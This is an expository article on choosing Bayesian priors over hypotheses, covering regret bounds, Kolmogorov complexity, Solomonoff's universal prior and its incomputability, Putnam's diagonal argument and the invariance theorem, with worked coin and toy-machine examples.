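# Choosing a prior over hypotheses: universal, speed, log-normal and exactly computable priors

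## What is a prior over hypotheses, and why does its choice matter?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to its hypotheses before it sees the data. Bayes' rule determines how those probabilities change as data come in, but it leaves the starting values open. A doctor weighing two diagnoses can base her prior on case records. No such records exist when the hypotheses are all the computer programs that might have produced a sequence of symbols, or all the environments an agent might be in. Such records are scarce when the unknown is a quantity that could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude.

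Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several priors for such cases. The best known is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work and favours hypotheses that short programs can express. Speed priors also penalise programs for their running time. Other priors give up much of that generality so that their probabilities can be calculated in practice. All of these priors rely on the same few pieces of mathematics.

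### Prediction with a weighted class of hypotheses

In the standard setting, a reasoner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time. Other problems can be put in this form. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that classifying objects becomes sequence prediction once one writes the examples and their labels in a row and predicts the next label.

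A hypothesis, here, is a rule that gives a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite string $x$. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses with non-zero prior probability, and $w(i)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $i$. The weights sum to at most one. Once the reasoner has seen $x$, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis the posterior weight

$$w(i \mid x) = \frac{w(i)\,\mu_i(x)}{\sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x)}.$$

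The denominator is the Bayesian mixture $\xi(x)$, the prior-weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses in the class assign to the data. To predict whether the next symbol will be $a$, the reasoner computes $\xi(xa)/\xi(x)$, which equals the average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their current posteriors, so it never has to decide which hypothesis is true.

How good are these predictions? The usual yardstick is log loss. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to the symbol that came up loses $-\log_2 p$ bits: nothing if it was certain and right, one bit at probability 1/2, two bits at 1/4, an infinite amount at zero. Losses add up over the sequence, and because conditional probabilities multiply, the total loss of the mixture on $x$ is simply $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. Regret is the extra cumulative loss of one predictor compared with another on the same data. The mixture's regret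 against any hypothesis $i$ in its class has a ceiling, and the proof takes three lines:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_j w(j)\,\mu_j(x) \;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w(i)$$

$$\text{regret against } i = -\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \mu_i(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i)$$

The first line is a property called dominance. One distribution dominates another if the probability it assigns is always at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the other assigns. Here that fraction is the prior weight. The last line bounds, in bits, the regret that a low weight can cause. The mixture's regret is at most one bit relative to a hypothesis with prior weight 1/2, ten bits for a weight of 1/1024, and about twenty for a weight of one in a million. The bound applies to the total over the whole sequence, however long it runs, so twenty bits matter little over a million symbols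 but a lot over thirty.

Sterkenburg (2026) derives the bound in this form in *Solomonoff Induction*. The proof does not assume that the data are random or that any hypothesis in the class is true, so the inequality holds for every string. If one of the hypotheses does generate the data, the mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

### Three coins and two priors

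Suppose a coin is either fair, lands heads with probability 0.9, or always lands heads. A reasoner with a flat prior gives each hypothesis probability 1/3. A second reasoner, who has handled many coins, has a sceptical prior that gives the fair hypothesis 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. Both watch ten tosses, which land seven heads, then a tail, then two more heads.

The likelihood of the seven heads is $0.5^7 \approx 0.008$ for the fair coin, $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$ for the 0.9 coin and 1 for the coin that always lands heads. Multiplying each likelihood by the coin's prior weight and dividing by the sum of these products gives the posteriors.

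| Moment | Prior | Fair | 0.9 | Always heads | Heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | Flat | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| | Sceptical | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| After seven heads | Flat | 0.5% | 32.2% | 67.3% | 96.5% |
| | Sceptical | 34.1% | 21.3% | 44.6% | 80.8% |
| After the tail | Flat | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0% | 87.0% |
| | Sceptical | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 54.4% |
| After all ten | Flat | 2.5% | 97.5% | 0% | 89.0% |
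| | Sceptical | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | 61.5% |

The two reasoners saw the same tosses and made no arithmetic mistakes, yet one is nearly sure that the coin is biased and the other still thinks it is probably fair. Their losses over the ten tosses also differ. The 0.9 hypothesis loses 4.69 bits. The flat mixture loses 6.24 bits, a regret of 1.55 against a ceiling of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, and the sceptical mixture loses 9.54 bits, a regret of 4.85 against a ceiling of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$.

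More data would close the gap. Another ten tosses with nine heads would raise the probability of the 0.9 coin to about 94%, even under the sceptical prior. In the long run the prior "washes out", as statisticians say, provided it gave the hypothesis a nonzero weight.

### A prior of zero is permanent

Suppose a reasoner splits the prior equally between the fair coin and the one that always lands heads, and gives the 0.9 coin zero. The single tail eliminates the always-heads hypothesis, so the fair coin has posterior probability 1. No later toss can change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies each old weight by a likelihood, so a weight of zero stays zero. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, this reasoner loses one bit per toss, while the 0.9 hypothesis loses 0.47 on average. The regret grows by about half a bit per toss forever, which is consistent with its upper bound of $-\log_2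 0 = \infty$. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, avoids this problem by reserving probability 0 for logical falsehoods and probability 1 for logical truths.

The advice is easy to break by accident. Let $\theta$ be the unknown proportion of ravens that are black, and spread the prior evenly over all values between 0 and 1. Each single value then has probability zero, even though each interval of values has positive probability. This includes $\theta = 1$, the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after $n$ black ravens and no others, the probability that the next $k$ will all be black is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. After seeing a thousand black ravens from a population of a million, the reasoner gives a probability of only about 0.1% that the whole million are black.

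One fix is to put half of the prior on $\theta = 1$ and spread the other half evenly. The posterior for "all ravens are black" is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 99% after a hundred black ravens. But favouring 1 over 0, 1/2 or $1/\pi$ seems arbitrary. A prior can't give every real number a positive probability, because there are uncountably many of them and the total would be infinite. It can give one to every number that a computer can calculate, because the programs that calculate them can be listed. Rathmanner and Hutter take this as an argument for letting programs define the hypothesis class.

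### Programs as hypotheses

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, makes the idea exact. It has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines the next step from the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. The Church–Turing thesis holds that Turing machines can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can simulate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. A universal machine is in effect a programming language, and the one used to measure program length is called the reference machine.

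A hypothesis can then be a program that either prints a definite sequence or calculates a probability for each next symbol. Each of the three coins above can be written as a program of a line or two. There are infinitely many programs, so no flat prior over them exists, and some must start with a lower probability than others. Equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity, and if every program started at zero, the reasoner could not learn anything.

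A prior can give a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$ if the programs form a prefix-free set, in which no program is the beginning of another. Without this restriction, the sum of the weights diverges, because there are $2^\ell$ strings of length $\ell$ and so each length contributes a total of 1. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free set, but 0 and 01 cannot both belong to one because 01 begins with 0. We can make any program fit by marking where it ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a scheme in which a header gives the number of digits in the program's length, then the length itself, and the program follows. With lengths in ordinary binary notation, a program of 1,000 bits needs 21 extra bits: ten ones, a zero, and the ten digits of the number 1,000.

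For a prefix-free set with codeword lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ldots$ the Kraft inequality holds:

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1.$$

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats each codeword as the opening binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The numbers that begin with a codeword of length $\ell$ fill an interval of width $2^{-\ell}$. Two such intervals overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set do not overlap, and their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a list of lengths satisfies the inequality, a prefix-free code with those lengths exists. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that any code a receiver can decode without ambiguity can be replaced by a prefix-free code with the same lengths, so dropping the prefix-free requirement would not allow shorter codewords.

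By the Kraft inequality, $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is a valid prior weight for a program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long. It is also the probability that a sequence of fair coin flips spells out $p$. The regret bound then implies that a mixture with these weights never falls more than $\ell(p)$ bits behind $p$.

Conversely, any prior gives a code in which hypothesis $i$ has a codeword of $-\log_2 w(i)$ bits, rounded up, because these lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a version of this construction under the name Shannon–Fano code. The number of short codewords is limited, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares this to the fact that at most four outcomes can have a probability of a quarter or more. Sterkenburg concludes that every prior gives more weight to hypotheses that are "simple"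 in some language, namely the one whose codewords match its weights, so an appeal to simplicity cannot justify a prior until someone has justified the language.

The most ambitious attempt to measure simplicity once and for all is Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s. The complexity of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine $U$:

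$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}.$$

A string of a thousand nines has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a thousand random digits has a complexity of about 3,300 bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the digits themselves. Priors use the version of complexity that restricts programs to a prefix-free set. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits this version to Leonid Levin, Péter Gács and Chaitin and attributes its success to the Kraft inequality, which keeps the sum of all the weights $2^{-K(x)}$ at or below 1.

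No algorithm computes $K$, so a prior built on $K$ cannot be computed exactly either. A program that prints $x$ gives an upper limit on $K(x)$, but ruling out a shorter one requires knowing which of the shorter programs finish, and no general method can determine that.

### Can anything justify a prior?

Philosophers call this the Problem of the Priors. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, sorts the answers into two camps. Objective Bayesians such as the physicist E. T. Jaynes hold that two people with the same prior information ought to assign the same prior probabilities, and look for rules that ensure this. Subjective Bayesians such as Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti require only coherence, meaning that the probabilities obey the probability axioms and change by Bayes' rule. They consider any coherent prior as good as another. Sterkenburg treats the subjectivist answer as the establishment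 view. On that view, a prior expresses inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nobody can justify absolutely.

The oldest objective rule, to treat all possibilities alike, shows why the subjectivists have the stronger case. The rule gives different priors depending on what counts as a possibility. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine drawing 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white ones. Someone who knows nothing might treat every count of black balls from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, or every sequence of 1,000 colours as equally likely. The second choice puts nearly all the probability on counts close to 500, because about $10^{300}$ sequences have exactly 500 black balls and only one has none.

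Indifference over whole sequences is worse because it prevents learning. If all binary sequences of a given length are equally likely, half of those that match any observed beginning continue with a one. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which state that all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible data sets. Testing methods on held-out data does not avoid this limit. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), preferring methods that do well in such tests must itself correspond to a bias towards some particular prior.

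Rathmanner and Hutter reject the premise as absurd. They argue that the world plainly has structure, that every scientist relies on it, and that a prior treating random noise and regular patterns as equally likely should be disregarded. Surely nobody holds such a prior. But relying on structure because it has worked so far is itself inductive reasoning, a circularity they acknowledge in a similar assumption by another author, and many different priors favor structure. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) offers a more modest answer. Many standard algorithms take a model as an input alongside the data, and we can fairly ask only that they do as well as possible relative to that model. The regret bound is such a guarantee, since it compares the mixture only with the hypotheses in its class and allows more regret relative to those with lower weight.

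In practice, statisticians often choose priors that are easy to compute and behave well as data accumulate. Lopez-Wild, who sympathises with the subjectivists, gives the example of a statistician who must put a prior on all possible probability distributions over the real line. This generally takes infinitely many parameters, and nobody has beliefs that detailed, so the chosen prior represents the statistician's beliefs only in part.

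Even if no prior is right absolutely, priors can be compared by their breadth, learning speed and computability. A prior's breadth is the range of hypotheses to which it gives non-zero weight. Its learning speed depends on how much weight it gives to the hypotheses that predict well, since its total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w(i)$ bits. Its computability is whether its predictions can be calculated, and with what resources. Priors over programs also depend on the choice of language, because a hypothesis that is short on one reference machine may be long on another.

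The remaining property is how well a prior guides decisions. For losses that always lie between 0 and 1, Rathmanner and Hutter show that the square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true hypothesis by at most $\sqrt{2 \ln (1/w)}$, where $w$ is that hypothesis's prior weight. If the informed predictor's total expected loss is 100 and $w$ is 1/100, the mixture's is at most about 170. The bound requires losses to have a limit, so it does not cover cases where an outcome is very improbable but the stakes are enormous. It also assumes that the reasoner's actions do not affect the data. An agent whose actions determine what it observes may never collect the evidence that would correct a bad prior.

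## What is the universal prior, and what does it guarantee?

The universal prior gives each program $p$ on the reference machine the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ and adds up the weights of all programs whose output agrees with the data. Solomonoff proposed it in a 1964 paper as one of several methods of prediction, and Levin made it rigorous around 1970. It is also called the Solomonoff prior or algorithmic probability.

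### Random programs instead of random data

The definition relies on a monotone Turing machine, which prints its output one symbol at a time and cannot erase any of it. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give this machine a one-way, read-only input tape, a one-way, write-only output tape, and a read-write work tape. Reading more of the program can therefore only lengthen the output. The machine need not halt, so a short program can print ones forever.

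Let $U$ be a universal monotone machine, and let fair coin flips supply its input bit by bit. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U(p)=x*$ means that $p$ makes $U$ print $x$, possibly followed by more symbols. The sum covers only minimal programs, meaning those that no longer print all of $x$ if their last bit is cut off. Including their extensions would count the same coin flips many times.

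A toy machine $T$ shows how the sum behaves, since universal machines are too complicated to work through by hand. If the input begins with 0, $T$ prints zeros forever. If it begins with 10, $T$ copies the rest of the input to the output. If it begins with 11, $T$ prints a single 1 and nothing more. We write $\lambda_T(x)$ for the probability that $T$'s output begins with $x$.

| Output begins with | Minimal programs | Probability |
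|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 100 | 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 |
| 1 | 11, 101 | 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 |
| 00 | 0, 1000 | 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 |
| 01 | 1001 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1010 | 1/16 |
| 11 | 1011 | 1/16 |

Before any data, the probability of a zero is 5/8. After one zero, the probability of another is (9/16)/(5/8), or 90%, and after ten zeros it is 99.98%. The input is random, but half of all inputs make $T$ print zeros, so the output is far from uniform.

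Treating programs as equally likely permits learning, although treating sequences as equally likely rules it out. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives $M$ by assuming that the world runs on a program of at most $l$ bits, padding every program to exactly $l$ bits with arbitrary digits, and treating all $2^l$ results as equally likely. A program of $\ell(p)$ bits has $2^{l-\ell(p)}$ padded versions, so its share of the total is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, whatever $l$ is. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a justification of Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg disputes that.

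### The missing probability

In the toy example, the probability of an output that begins with 1 is 3/8, but 10 and 11 together have only 1/8. The missing 1/4 belongs to inputs that begin with 11, after which $T$ prints one symbol and falls silent. This makes $\lambda_T$ a semimeasure, a function $\nu$ that satisfies

$$\nu(\text{empty string}) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x0)+\nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

A probability measure satisfies both conditions with equality. $M$ never satisfies the second with equality, because every universal machine has programs that print $x$ and then stop. Wood and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss. For any program that prints a string $x$ of length $n$, another program can run it until $n$ symbols have appeared and then print nothing more. The extra instructions take $K(n)$ bits plus a constant, so the fraction of $M(x)$ lost is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$.

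Some authors interpret the missing part as the probability that the data, or even the universe, will end. Sterkenburg objects that one could encode such an ending in the binary sequence itself, and he regards semimeasures mainly as a technical device.

Solomonoff also described a way to restore the missing probability. His normalisation sets $M_{\text{norm}}$ of the empty string to 1 and then works forward one symbol at a time:

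$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa) = M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

Normalization keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible next symbols and rescales them to add up to one. In the toy example, it raises the probability of 10 from 1/16 to 3/16. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that $M_{\text{norm}}(x)$ is never smaller than $M(x)$, so it dominates everything that $M$ dominates and predicts just as well. Another repair removes every program whose output is finite and multiplies what remains by a constant. Both repairs make the prior harder to compute.

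### The same prior as a mixture of hypotheses

$M$ assigns probabilities to data. To see what prior over hypotheses it implies, one can write it as a Bayesian mixture.

The obvious hypothesis class is the set of all computable measures, those whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision. Solomonoff considered a mixture over this class in 1964. The trouble, as Hutter explains, is that no algorithm can list the class, because none can tell in general whether a program always delivers an answer or whether its answers form a measure. Levin therefore enlarged it to include all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its values from below, with estimates that never decrease and that converge to the right value. An algorithm can list these semimeasures, because they are the output distributions $\lambda_T$ of the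 monotone machines, and each machine has a finite description. With the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the mixture is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

The link with $M$ comes from the way a universal machine works. It first reads a header $I(i)$ that identifies some machine $T_i$, and it then runs the rest of its input as a program for $T_i$. Sorting the programs in the definition of $M$ by their headers gives

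$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x).$$

The headers form a prefix-free set, so by the Kraft inequality their weights sum to at most one. $M$ is therefore a mixture over the whole class.

Conversely, any mixture over the class with positive, lower semicomputable weights $w_i$ equals $M$ for some universal machine. To construct this machine, we approximate each $w_i$ from below, write each increase in the estimate as a sum of terms $2^{-k}$, and give $T_i$ a new $k$-bit header for each term. The machine reads a header and runs the corresponding $T_i$. An extension of the Kraft inequality ensures that an algorithm can keep finding unused headers of the right lengths.

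Mathematicians had long known that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that they define exactly the same set of priors, except for the value for the empty string. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, showed that the coin need not be fair. Varying the reference machine yields the same set of priors for any computable random source that gives every individual infinite sequence probability zero, such as a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Sterkenburg's later work combines the two results under the name "representation theorem".

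The agreement is on the total $M(x)$. The weights on the hypotheses behind it can differ, so $M$ determines what to predict but not how much to believe each hypothesis. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an example with three hypotheses, one of which is an equal blend of the other two. A prior of 1/3 on each of the three gives exactly the same predictions as a prior of 1/2 on each of the two unblended ones.

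Dominance is a slightly weaker property than being a universal prior. Wood and colleagues take a semimeasure that dominates the whole class and adjust it so that the first symbol is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each. The result still dominates the class, but it loses no probability at the first step, so it cannot be an $M$ for any universal machine. Convergence proofs use only dominance. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra structure of $M$ helps prediction.

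### Solomonoff's convergence bound

Suppose that a computable measure $\mu$ generates the data. Write $x_{<t}$ for the symbols before the $t$-th, and $\mathbf{E}$ for the average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 puts a ceiling on the total squared error of $M$'s predictions:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

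The bound holds up to an additive constant that depends on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter sum the errors for both symbols, so their bound is twice as large.

The proof begins with dominance, for which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the constant $2^{-K(\mu)}$. $M$'s regret against $\mu$ is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits on every string, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural logarithms. The same bound holds for the expected regret over $n$ symbols, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_n$.

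Log losses add up over the sequence, so $D_n$ splits into one term per symbol, $D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}[d_t]$, where $d_t$ is the expected extra loss on symbol $t$ given the symbols before it.

The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that $d_t$ is at least twice the squared error of the prediction. For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and $M$ gives 0.6, $d_t$ is at least 0.0204, and twice the squared error is 0.02. The total squared error is therefore at most $\frac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2$ for every $n$, and so also in the limit.

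If $K(\mu) = 1000$ bits, the length of a 125-character program, then the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most 347, ignoring the additive constant. On average, at most 1,386 predictions are off by 0.5 or more, and at most about 34,700 by 0.1 or more. Over a million symbols, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.019. But a predictor that ignores the data and always answers 1/2 has a squared error of at most 0.25 per symbol, so for the first 1,386 symbols the bound is no better than that predictor's.

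If a 1,000-bit program prints a deterministic sequence, $M$'s total log loss on that sequence never exceeds 1,000 bits, so $M$ can give the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times.

In the raven example from the previous section, if a 20-bit program prints ones forever, $M$ gives a run of $n$ black ravens a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, however large $n$ is. This probability falls as $n$ grows but stays above that bound, so it converges to a positive number. The probability that the next $k$ ravens will all be black is a ratio of two such values, so it approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even for very large $k$. Under the evenly spread prior, this probability went to zero as $k$ grew.

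Hutter argues that $M$ also eases two older difficulties. The first is that indifference gave conflicting priors for the urn, depending on which quantity one treated evenly. With weights of $2^{-K(\theta)}$, replacing $\theta$ by $\sqrt\theta$ changes a weight by at most a constant factor, because a short program converts one description into the other. The second is choosing a prior for a theory invented after seeing the evidence. The universal prior gives the theory a weight of $2^{-K}$ regardless of when it was invented. A theory that writes the observations into its assumptions is about as complex as they are, so its weight is correspondingly low.

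### What the total leaves open

The bound on total error does not determine when the errors occur. Hutter shows that after $n$ ones in a row, the probability that $M$ gives to a zero is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to constant factors, so it is higher when $n$ has a short description. After $2^{20}$ sunrises, for example, $M$ gives a higher probability to the sun not rising the next day than it does after a typical number of similar size. Hutter admits that this looks odd but finds it "not completely absurd", since some processes do change at round numbers, and engineers did expect software failures on 1 January 2000. The bound on total error limits how often such spikes can occur and how high they can be.

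The total bound can also be looser than necessary. If every symbol in a sequence is the same whole picture, with a complexity of a million bits, the total bound allows about a million errors. A sharper result that Hutter cites bounds the errors still to come by the complexity of $\mu$ given the data so far, plus $K(n)$. After the first picture, little remains to be learned, so this bound drops to a small constant.

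The data may come from a source that isn't computable, such as a coin that lands heads with a probability no program can calculate. The evenly spread prior over $\theta$ still gives a computable mixture, whose regret against the true coin is only about ten bits after a million tosses. That mixture is in Levin's class, so $M$ loses at most a constant number of bits more than the mixture does. Hutter extends the argument to every computable predictor, whatever the source of the data.

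*Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) distinguishes universal reliability from universal optimality. A universally reliable predictor does almost as well as someone who knows the mechanism behind the data, and a universally optimal one does almost as well as any other possible method. Solomonoff's version of reliability assumes that the mechanism is computable, which is hard to verify. Optimality needs no assumption about nature, but it requires specifying which methods are possible. If these are algorithms, the best predictor should be an algorithm too.

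### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method of prediction can eventually detect every computable pattern. He had required a universal method to meet both conditions. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a logic of induction that would fix by rule how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no predictor meets both. Suppose a program calculates a predictor's probabilities. We can use that program to build a sequence.

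1. Calculate the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next symbol.
2. If it is above 1/2, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Add this symbol to the data and return to step 1.

These steps form an algorithm, so the sequence is computable. The predictor gives the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2 at every position, so it never converges to the right predictions and has a log loss of at least one bit per symbol, while the program that generates the sequence has zero loss.

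The procedure can be applied to Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from the evenly spread prior. After $n$ symbols, of which $n_1$ were ones, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. The first four probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, so the procedure writes 1, 0, 1 and 0. The result is 101010…, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. One could add a hypothesis for alternating sequences, but the procedure would then produce another sequence that the improved predictor predicts badly.

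Since $M$ detects every computable pattern, it must violate the second condition. Leike and Hutter derive a contradiction from the assumption that $M$ is computable. Its predictions would then be computable too, and the procedure would yield a computable sequence whose first $t$ symbols have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But dominance requires that probability to stay above a fixed positive number. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) credits Solomonoff with a proof that every distribution with the same convergence guarantee is incomputable.

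### How Levin's class avoids the argument

The same kind of argument applies to ordinary functions. Suppose an algorithm could list all computable functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that give an answer for every whole number. Then $g(n) = f_n(n)+1$ would be computable, would always give an answer, and would differ from every function on the list. So no algorithm can list them all. But an algorithm can list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. If $f_n(n)$ never produces a value, neither does $f_n(n)+1$, so there is no contradiction.

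Levin enlarged the class of priors in the same way, from computable measures to semimeasures, which correspond to machines that may stop producing output. An algorithm can list the semimeasures, and the mixture over all of them, $M$, is itself in the class. $M$ dominates every member of its own class, whereas no computable measure dominates all computable measures.

An algorithm can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to its estimate whenever a minimal program $p$ has printed $x$. The estimate never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. But nobody can tell how far it still has to rise, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may yet print $x$.

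Predictions are harder, because $M(x1)/M(x)$ is a ratio of two rising estimates. If the estimates are 0.06 for $M(x1)$ and 0.10 for $M(x)$, the prediction is 60%. If the search then finds programs with total weight 0.05 that print $x0$, the prediction falls to 0.06/0.15, or 40%. Another 0.05 from programs that print $x1$ raises it to 0.11/0.20, or 55%. The prediction eventually converges, so it is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close if the algorithm has run long enough, but there is no general way to know how long is enough.

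Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approximate $M$'s predictions from below. Their proof uses sequences in which every symbol appears twice in a row. By an earlier theorem, there is such a sequence on which $M$'s probability for the second symbol of each pair does not converge to 1. If $M$'s predictions were lower semicomputable, one could build a semimeasure that copies them for the first symbol of each pair and assigns probability 1 to repeating it. This semimeasure would be in Levin's class, and the ratio of its probability to $M$'s would grow without limit on that sequence, which contradicts dominance.

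Sterkenburg's proof is shorter and closer to Putnam's. Suppose an algorithm can approximate the predictions from below. A search through ever longer runs of ones, refining the estimates along the way, will then find a run after which $M$ gives a 1 probability above 1/2. The search must end because $M$ converges on the sequence of all ones. Adding a 0 after that run and repeating the search from there, without end, builds an infinite sequence. Each search ends for the same reason, so the whole sequence is computable. But $M$ gave a 1 probability above 1/2 at each of the sequence's infinitely many zeros, which contradicts convergence on computable sequences.

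The repaired versions of $M$ are no easier to compute, as Leike and Hutter's results show.

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| $M$ without finite outputs, rescaled or not | Not limit-computable on some reference machines | Not limit-computable on some reference machines |

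Nothing in the table is computable, and the items listed as limit-computable are not lower semicomputable either. Removing finite outputs reduces computability the most because it requires knowing which programs will print forever.

### Is an incomputable ideal worth having?

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg argues that Levin's escape does not satisfy Putnam's demands. $M$ does meet the first condition read literally, since it converges on every computable sequence. But he holds that the two conditions belong together, because a universal method should be both possible and as good as any possible method. $M$ is optimal among predictors from lower semicomputable semimeasures, and he sees no natural reason to regard these as the possible methods. They include predictors that nobody can run, so the class is too wide. $M$'s own predictions are not even lower semicomputable, so it also falls short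 on computability. Sterkenburg thinks it sounder to conclude that no universal prediction method exists than to call $M$ the best available compromise.

Allowing all limit-computable predictors would not avoid Putnam's construction, because it works again if the machine carrying it out can look up which programs halt. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every higher level of incomputability.

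Sterkenburg also considers how a forecaster would use $M$, which requires stopping the approximation at some point and announcing a number. If an algorithm decides when to stop, the forecaster is following a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no algorithm decides, the forecaster cannot carry out the method. If we give up computability altogether, he sees no reason to prefer $M$ to the plain mixture over computable measures, which is a true probability measure and rests on a more natural assumption.

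Advocates of $M$ accept the theorems but want the prior to serve as a standard. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems", and Hutter likewise recommends that practitioners aim at it. Leike and Hutter require any ideal to be at least limit-computable, since otherwise no ordinary machine could approach it. $M$ is limit-computable, while Hutter describes the plain mixture over computable measures as "completely incomputable". This is a good reason to accept semimeasures if approximation is the aim.

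It does not rescue the guarantee, though, because Solomonoff's bound holds for $M$, and any program used in place of $M$ fails forever on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg is right on the question Putnam asked. The use of $M$ as a gold standard has to be justified by the approximations it inspires, and whether "approximating $M$" is a useful guide for computable methods is a separate dispute.

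## How much depends on the language in which programs are written?

A hypothesis that takes 50 bits on one reference machine may take 5,000 on another, so its weight under the universal prior depends on the choice of machine. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Solomonoff hinted at it in 1964, and Kolmogorov and Chaitin stated it independently later that decade.

### The invariance theorem

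Let $U$ and $V$ be universal machines. Since $U$ can simulate any machine, there is a string $z$ that makes it behave like $V$, so that $U(zp) = V(p)$ for every program $p$. The string $z$ is a translator, or interpreter, for $V$'s language. Let $c$ be its length in bits. If $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on $V$, then $zp$ prints $x$ on $U$, and therefore

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

Swapping the machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, where the constant $c'$ is the length of a translator for $U$ written in $V$'s language. The two complexities of any string therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator.

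The proof carries over to the priors. Every program $p$ that adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to $M_V(x)$ has a counterpart $zp$ that adds $2^{-\ell(p)-c}$ to $M_U(x)$, so

$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x).$$

Any two universal priors thus dominate each other, and the total log loss of $M_U$ exceeds that of $M_V$ by at most $c$ bits on any data.

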